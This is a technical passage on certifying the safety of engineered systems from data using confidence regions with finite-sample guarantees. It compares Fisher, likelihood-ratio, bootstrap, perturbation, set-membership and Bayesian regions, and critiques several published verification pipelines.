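A verifier can soundly use a region with a finite-sample guarantee if the guarantee's assumptions hold for the system under test. If the region contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of a false certificate is at most δ. The Fisher-information ellipsoid, the ordinary likelihood-ratio region and most bootstrap regions do not give this bound at a given sample size, and Bayesian credible regions give it only on average over the prior.

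### The bound on false certificates

Let C be a region with confidence level 1 − δ, and let E be an outer enclosure of C. The verifier issues a certificate only if it proves that every parameter in E is safe.

If the true parameter θ* is safe, no certificate can be false. If θ* is unsafe and lies in E, then E contains an unsafe parameter, so a correct verifier cannot complete the proof. A false certificate therefore requires θ* to lie outside E, and hence outside C:

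P(false certificate) ≤ P(θ* ∉ E) ≤ P(θ* ∉ C) ≤ δ.

This holds for every θ* and at the actual sample size. It relies only on the verifier being correct, so it applies to reachability analysis and other proof methods. If the region is empty, the engineer should refuse to certify, which can only lower the probability of a false certificate.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, prove the same bound and apply it to two satellites about to pass close to each other. They draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, and the operator moves a satellite whenever the ellipsoids come closer than the satellites' combined radius. If each ellipsoid extends to four standard deviations, the collision probability under this rule is at most 0.227%, twice the probability that a single ellipsoid misses its satellite's true position.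 The calculation assumes Gaussian estimation errors, so it is only approximate when tracking data are scarce.

The bound limits how often an unsafe system receives a certificate, but not the share of certificates that are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 systems at δ = 0.05, and 100 of them are unsafe. It should expect at most five false certificates. But if the data are so poor that only 20 of the 900 safe systems pass, five false certificates would be a fifth of the 25 issued.

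### Several requirements and repeated attempts

The engineer can use one region to check any number of requirements without correcting for multiple comparisons. A certificate can be false only if θ* lies outside the region, which happens with probability at most δ. With 20 requirements and δ = 0.05, all the certificates are correct with probability at least 95%. The same guarantee holds if the engineer adds a requirement or redesigns the controller after seeing the region.

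Each region computed from new data is another chance to miss θ*. If the engineer repeats the experiment up to ten times and stops at the first successful proof, the probability of a false certificate can reach 40% with independent 95% regions. Using δ/10 for each attempt keeps the overall probability at or below δ. If the number of attempts has no limit, the engineer can use δ/(j(j + 1)) for attempt j, because these values add up to δ.

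Published verification methods have made this mistake. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) examines methods for systems that move between states at random, depending on the chosen actions. These methods estimate the transition probabilities from samples, bound the probability of reaching a goal, and collect more samples if the bounds are too wide. Most of them use the whole of δ again in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Kueffner and colleagues prove that when δ is small, standard intervals around an observed frequency will, for some transition probabilities, almost surely be wrong at some sample size.

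How the engineer divides δ among the rounds also affects the width of such an interval, which is roughly proportional to √(log(1/δⱼ)/nⱼ), where δⱼ is the share of δ for round j and nⱼ is the number of samples so far. If δⱼ halves every round and each round adds the same number of samples, log(1/δⱼ) grows as fast as nⱼ, so the width never shrinks to zero. For δ = 0.05, log(1/δⱼ) in round 100 is about 72 with halving and about 12 with the rule δⱼ = δ/(j(j + 1)).

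Confidence sequences, which hold at all sample sizes at once, avoid separate rounds. Using them with a new sampling procedure, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) constructs confidence sequences for any model with a known likelihood. It extends the running likelihood ratio by averaging each prediction over many parameter values instead of using a single estimate.

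Choosing the method after seeing the results needs a correction too. If the engineer builds three different 95% regions and uses whichever one allows the proof, the probability of a false certificate can be as high as 15%.

Requiring the proof to succeed for every one of several regions chosen in advance keeps the error probability at most δ if at least one of the regions is valid. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) describes this rule for clinical studies, where analysts may be unsure which of several assumptions is true and so reject only when every test rejects. An engineer who doesn't know whether the noise is symmetric or exchangeable could build one region from sign flips and another from permutations, and issue a certificate only if the proof succeeds for both. The bound then holds if either assumption is true, although certificates become harder to obtain.

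### Certification as a test of every unsafe parameter

A region allows a safety proof only if it contains no unsafe parameter. The region consists of the parameters that a test does not reject, so certifying safety means rejecting every unsafe parameter at level δ. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The original version combines finitely many hypotheses, but the set of unsafe parameters is usually uncountable. *Familial inference* (2022) uses the same structure for an uncountable family. Like test inversion, an intersection-union test needs no correction for multiple testing.

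The engineer may use a different test for each unsafe parameter, and can aim these tests at the requirement in question. Suppose the engineer guessed before the experiment that A = 1.2 and k = 0.6. For each unsafe pair θ, let d(θ) be the guessed curve's predictions at the eight measurement times minus the predictions of θ, and calculate

z(θ) = r(θ)·d(θ) / (σ|d(θ)|).

If θ is the true pair, z(θ) has a standard normal distribution, because d(θ) does not depend on the data. A large z(θ) means the residuals point from the unsafe curve towards the guessed one. The test rejects θ at δ = 0.05 if z(θ) exceeds 1.645. A bad guess makes a certificate less likely but does not weaken the bound on the probability of a false one.

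For the eight readings in the sign-flipping example, z(θ) is above 4.2 for every unsafe pair, so these tests certify the system even at δ = 0.0001, where the threshold is 3.72. They have an advantage over the exact region S(θ) ≤ 0.155 because they measure discrepancies in a single direction instead of all eight. Each additional requirement needs a new set of tests, and the engineer has to divide δ among the sets if they differ, so a general-purpose region may be better when there are many requirements.

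### Comparing the regions

The table compares the regions for a well-specified model. Any region that is not already a simple shape also needs an outer enclosure before the verifier can use it.

| Region | Main assumptions | Guarantee at sample size n | What breaks it | Form of the set | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-information ellipsoid | Smooth, identifiable model | None | Curvature, weak signal | Ellipsoid | One fit |
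| Likelihood-ratio region with chi-square threshold | Smooth model, known likelihood | None in general | Small samples, wrong likelihood | Contour, possibly in pieces | One fit, enclosure |
| Bootstrap region | Fitted model resembles the true one | None in most versions | Distribution of the statistic changes with θ | Interval, ellipsoid or contour | Often 1,000 or more fits |
| Exact region from a known noise distribution | Known distribution | Coverage exactly 1 − δ | Wrong distribution | Accept-or-reject test | Enclosure, sometimes simulation |
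| Perturbation region | Symmetric or exchangeable noise | Coverage exactly 1 − δ | Noise without the assumed symmetry | Accept-or-reject test | At least 1/δ statistics per candidate |
| Split likelihood-ratio region | Known likelihood or a sub-Gaussian noise bound | Coverage at least 1 − δ | Understated noise | Contour, possibly in pieces | Larger region, enclosure |
| Self-normalised region | Linear parameters, sub-Gaussian noise with known σ | Coverage at least 1 − δ | Understated σ | Ellipsoid | Larger region |
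| Set-membership region | Known bound on every noise value | Always contains θ* | One noise value above the bound | Polyhedron if linear in θ | More constraints with more data |
| Bayesian credible region | Prior describes how parameters arise | 1 − δ on average over the prior | Wrong prior, inaccurate sampling | Samples or contour | Calculating the posterior |

For a model linear in its parameters, the self-normalised ellipsoid is the most convenient choice with a guarantee, because it needs no enclosure algorithm and allows feedback. For the decay curve with known Gaussian noise, exact tests give a better result than splitting the data. Perturbation regions need the weakest assumptions about the noise but are harder to pass to a verifier. Szentpéteri and colleagues, for example, drew theirs only by testing a grid of candidates.

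A guaranteed region can also be unbounded. *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Method* (2024) notes that, even for linear models, a sign-perturbed region is bounded only if the original inputs and the sign-flipped inputs each span the whole parameter space. If the region is unbounded, the engineer must either pass it to the verifier as it is or refuse to certify.

### Failure probabilities of one in a million

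A failure probability δ of 5% is too high for many safety-critical systems. The table shows how the size of a region changes when δ falls to 10⁻⁶. Each entry is n times the squared radius of a region for the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1. The self-normalised bound uses V̄ = V/5. The last row gives the average for one even split, using the formula of Dunn and colleagues.

| Region | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
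|---|---|---|
| Chi-square region | 5.99 | 27.6 |
| Self-normalised region | 11.5 | 37.5 |
| Split likelihood-ratio region | 20.0 | 63.3 |

All three grow with log(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 13.8. As δ gets smaller, the guaranteed regions shrink relative to the chi-square region, because part of each one's extra size does not depend on δ. The split region's squared radius goes from 3.3 times the chi-square region's to 2.3 times.

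The chi-square region is exact in this example, but nobody has checked whether its threshold is accurate this far into the tail for a nonlinear model. The largest coverage study described above used 50,000 data sets for each sample size. Even if the region never missed in a study of that size, its miss rate could be as high as 6 × 10⁻⁵, or 60 times the permitted rate. Observing about 100 misses at a rate of 10⁻⁶ would take 100 million simulated data sets for each parameter value.

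Perturbation methods keep their exact coverage at δ = 10⁻⁶, but they need a million statistics for every candidate. On a grid of 400 pairs, the global-fit-gap method would require about 400 million nonlinear fits. The data must also allow enough different perturbations. With sign flips, the residual-perturbed gradient needs at least 21 readings. Flipping all the signs leaves its statistic unchanged, so 20 readings give only 524,288 distinct pairs of patterns. Ten readings are enough for permutations, since they have about 3.6 million orderings. A Monte Carlo test with known noise needs 999,999 simulations per candidate, but the number of readings does not limit it.

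At such a small δ, the assumptions can matter more than the region. Suppose each reading has one chance in 100,000 of a sensor glitch that the noise model does not include. The probability of at least one glitch in eight readings is about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The engineer can then guarantee only a false-certificate probability of at most δ plus this amount, which is about 81 times the target, and reducing δ further would barely lower that bound.

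### Deciding the decay requirement

For the eight readings, the best-fitting unsafe pair is A = 0.69 and k = 0.21, with a sum of squares of 0.230. The verifier can therefore prove safety from a region S(θ) ≤ c only if c is below 0.230. The table applies this rule to the exact chi-square region and the ordinary likelihood-ratio region, and also includes the tests aimed at the guess A = 1.2, k = 0.6.

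| δ | Exact chi-square region | Likelihood-ratio region | Tests aimed at the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Safe (c = 0.155) | Safe (c = 0.108) | Safe |
| 0.001 | Not proved (c = 0.261) | Safe (c = 0.186) | Safe |
| 10⁻⁶ | Not proved (c = 0.427) | Not proved (c = 0.324) | Not proved |

At δ = 0.05, the exact region is enough for a certificate with a proven error bound. At δ = 0.001, the likelihood-ratio region still allows the proof, but its stated level is only asymptotic. The aimed tests also allow the proof at this level, with an exact guarantee. At δ = 10⁻⁶, none of the methods can certify the system with these data. If the guess is close to the truth, the aimed tests could usually certify it with four times as many readings of each measurement.

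The engineer has to choose δ and the method before looking at the readings. Trying all nine combinations and reporting the most favourable certificate would invalidate the stated bound.

### The case for asymptotic regions

An asymptotic region is often smaller than a finite-sample one, so a verifier can use it to prove more safe systems safe, as happened with the readings that lie exactly on the true curve. The smaller regions can also be accurate, as most of the linearised intervals in Chen and Jennrich's survey were. If an engineer has plenty of data and a model with little curvature, requiring a finite-sample guarantee may mean rejecting a safe system for little practical benefit.

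Asymptotic regions are also useful for finding counterexamples. If a quick search of the ellipsoid finds an unsafe pair that fits the readings well, the data do not yet rule out danger. This conclusion does not depend on the region's coverage, because refusing a certificate cannot certify an unsafe system.

An engineer issuing a safety certificate cannot tell from a single data set whether the ellipsoid has missed the true parameter. Good average performance gives little assurance if the errors tend to fall in the dangerous direction, as they do for the linearised interval for A exp(−6k). When the noise distribution is known, a Monte Carlo test gives the likelihood-ratio region exact coverage and keeps its favourable shape.

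A sensible compromise is to use the asymptotic region as a first check and issue a certificate only if the proof also succeeds with a guaranteed region. The first check can only add refusals, so the bound of δ still holds.

### Bayesian credible regions

A 95% credible region contains the parameter with posterior probability 95%, given the data and a prior distribution π. If nature really draws the parameter from π, the region's coverage satisfies

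∫ P_θ(θ ∈ C) π(θ) dθ = 1 − δ.

The probability of a false certificate, averaged over the prior, is then at most δ. This guarantee suits a factory that makes thousands of similar devices and knows how their parameters vary. It does not bound the probability of a false certificate for a single device with a fixed unsafe parameter. If the prior gives all unsafe parameters together a probability of 1%, a region that never contains any of them can still have 99% coverage on average.

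Satellite operators face a version of this problem when they calculate the probability of a collision from uncertain tracking data. If the uncertainty in two satellites' relative position is ten times their combined radius, the calculated probability of a miss is at least 99.5%, even if they are on a collision course, because a large uncertainty spreads the probability over a wide area. Balch and colleagues found that lowering the alarm threshold does not reliably fix this. With a threshold used at NASA, which treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk, the chance of recognising an impending head-on collision is 91.2% when the uncertainty is 10 times the combined radius, 64.8% at 20 times, and zero above about 34 times.

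Balch and colleagues prove that every continuous posterior distribution with a bounded density has "false confidence", meaning that some false statement almost always receives a high probability. Any true parameter value has a small neighbourhood that almost always receives little posterior probability, so the false statement that the parameter lies outside it almost always receives a high probability. Since the neighbourhood can be made as small as necessary, the theorem does not show that every posterior safety claim is misleading. Balch and colleagues say that users must check whether the affected statements matter in their application.

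A Bayesian calculation can still produce a region with a finite-sample guarantee. Kirschner and colleagues compare the likelihood at each parameter with its average over the prior. By Bayes' rule, this means keeping every θ for which

posterior density at θ ≥ δ × prior density at θ.

This is the prior-averaging region described earlier, so a poor prior makes it larger but does not invalidate its guarantee. It differs from the usual credible region, which includes parameters in order of decreasing posterior density until their total posterior probability reaches 1 − δ.

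### When the model is wrong

The bound on false certificates assumes that some θ* reproduces the real system. If no θ* does, none of the regions in the table protects against a false certificate, as in the earlier example of a decay that levels off at 0.25.

The engineer can allow for error in the curve if they know from physics that the real quantity stays within η of some decay curve at all times from 0.5 to 6. They subtract η from the size of each residual, replace negative results with zero, and keep every pair (A, k) whose sum of squares is then at most 0.155. For that curve, the reduced residuals are no larger than the noise, so coverage is still at least 95%. The requirement becomes A exp(−6k) + η ≤ 0.2. For the eight readings, the proof succeeds with η = 0.02 but fails with η = 0.03.

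This still depends on η, which the readings cannot establish at time 6 because they stop at time 4. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about certifying planned actions from scarce data. Its guarantee requires the user to supply a valid bound, and where the data constrain the plan matters more than the number of samples.

### Published pipelines

Some control methods pass a Fisher-information set directly to a robust design procedure. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024) does this for linear systems with noisy outputs. It assumes that the set validly describes the uncertainty, while acknowledging that this is generally true only for identifiable models and in the limit of large data. The robust design protects every system in the set, but the stated probability that the set contains the real system holds only asymptotically.

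*Data-Driven Robust Covariance Control for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2023) uses a chi-square radius to bound the error in its noise estimate. The bound depends on an explicit assumption that this error is Gaussian, which the paper motivates with a large-sample theorem. That theorem normally applies to a fixed number of unknowns, but here each time step adds another unknown noise vector, so more data do not automatically justify the assumption.

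Set membership gives a stronger conclusion if its noise bound is right. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) encloses all linear models consistent with the data and searches for a barrier certificate, a function whose values show that no trajectory can cross from the safe states into the unsafe ones. If the noise bound holds, a certificate that works for the whole set is also correct for the real system. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* instead calibrates a model's prediction errors on held-out data, so it needs neither a noise bound nor a parameter region. But its guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the data, and a controller designed afterwards will generally produce different inputs.

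In probabilistic model checking, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, obtain a parameter region from exact binomial intervals. One of their examples is a Mars rover whose chance of successful communication at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the coefficients are known and θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of two satellite channels. An interval from l to u for this chance limits the parameters to

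l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

Combining these limits for all positions usually gives a much tighter region than the one obtained by treating each transition separately. The method divides δ among the intervals and computes with outer enclosures, so the 99.9% guarantee holds if the transition samples are independent and the model's structure is correct. If the region is empty, which happens with probability at most δ for a correct model, the method falls back on the original intervals. This uses no additional δ, because both results rely on the same intervals being correct.

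Schnitzer and colleagues also test their method with adaptive sampling, where earlier results determine which actions the system tries next. The number of observations of each transition then depends on earlier outcomes, so the coverage guarantee of an exact binomial interval for a fixed sample size no longer holds automatically. Confidence sequences like those of Kueffner and colleagues would restore the guarantee.

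Two other pipelines are Bayesian. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) calculates which parameters satisfy a requirement and reports their total posterior probability as the "confidence" that the system is safe. In one example, this confidence rose from 0.028 under a uniform prior to 0.91 after the data were included. It is a valid posterior probability if the prior is appropriate, but it does not bound how often the method would approve a system with a particular unsafe parameter.

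In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) draw parameters from the posterior and search for a barrier certificate that works for all of them. They then test it on new posterior samples, and 232 successful tests give 99.9% confidence that the certificate is valid for the real system with probability at least 95%. The theorem assumes that the true parameters come from the prior and that the posterior samples are independent, so this guarantee also holds on average over the prior.

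The method found a candidate certificate in each of 50 simulated runs of a two-dimensional neuron model, with 2,000 measurements per run. Of these candidates, 36 passed the tests, and all 36 were valid for the true system. This is encouraging, but 36 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%, and all the runs used the same true parameters, which were very close to the centre of the prior.

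When a candidate fails, Lefringhausen and colleagues allow the user to draw new samples, adjust the settings and try again. Each attempt gives a bad candidate another chance to pass, so the 0.1% probability of an unrepresentative test set has to cover all the attempts together. Dividing it by the maximum number of attempts would require few extra test samples, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks.
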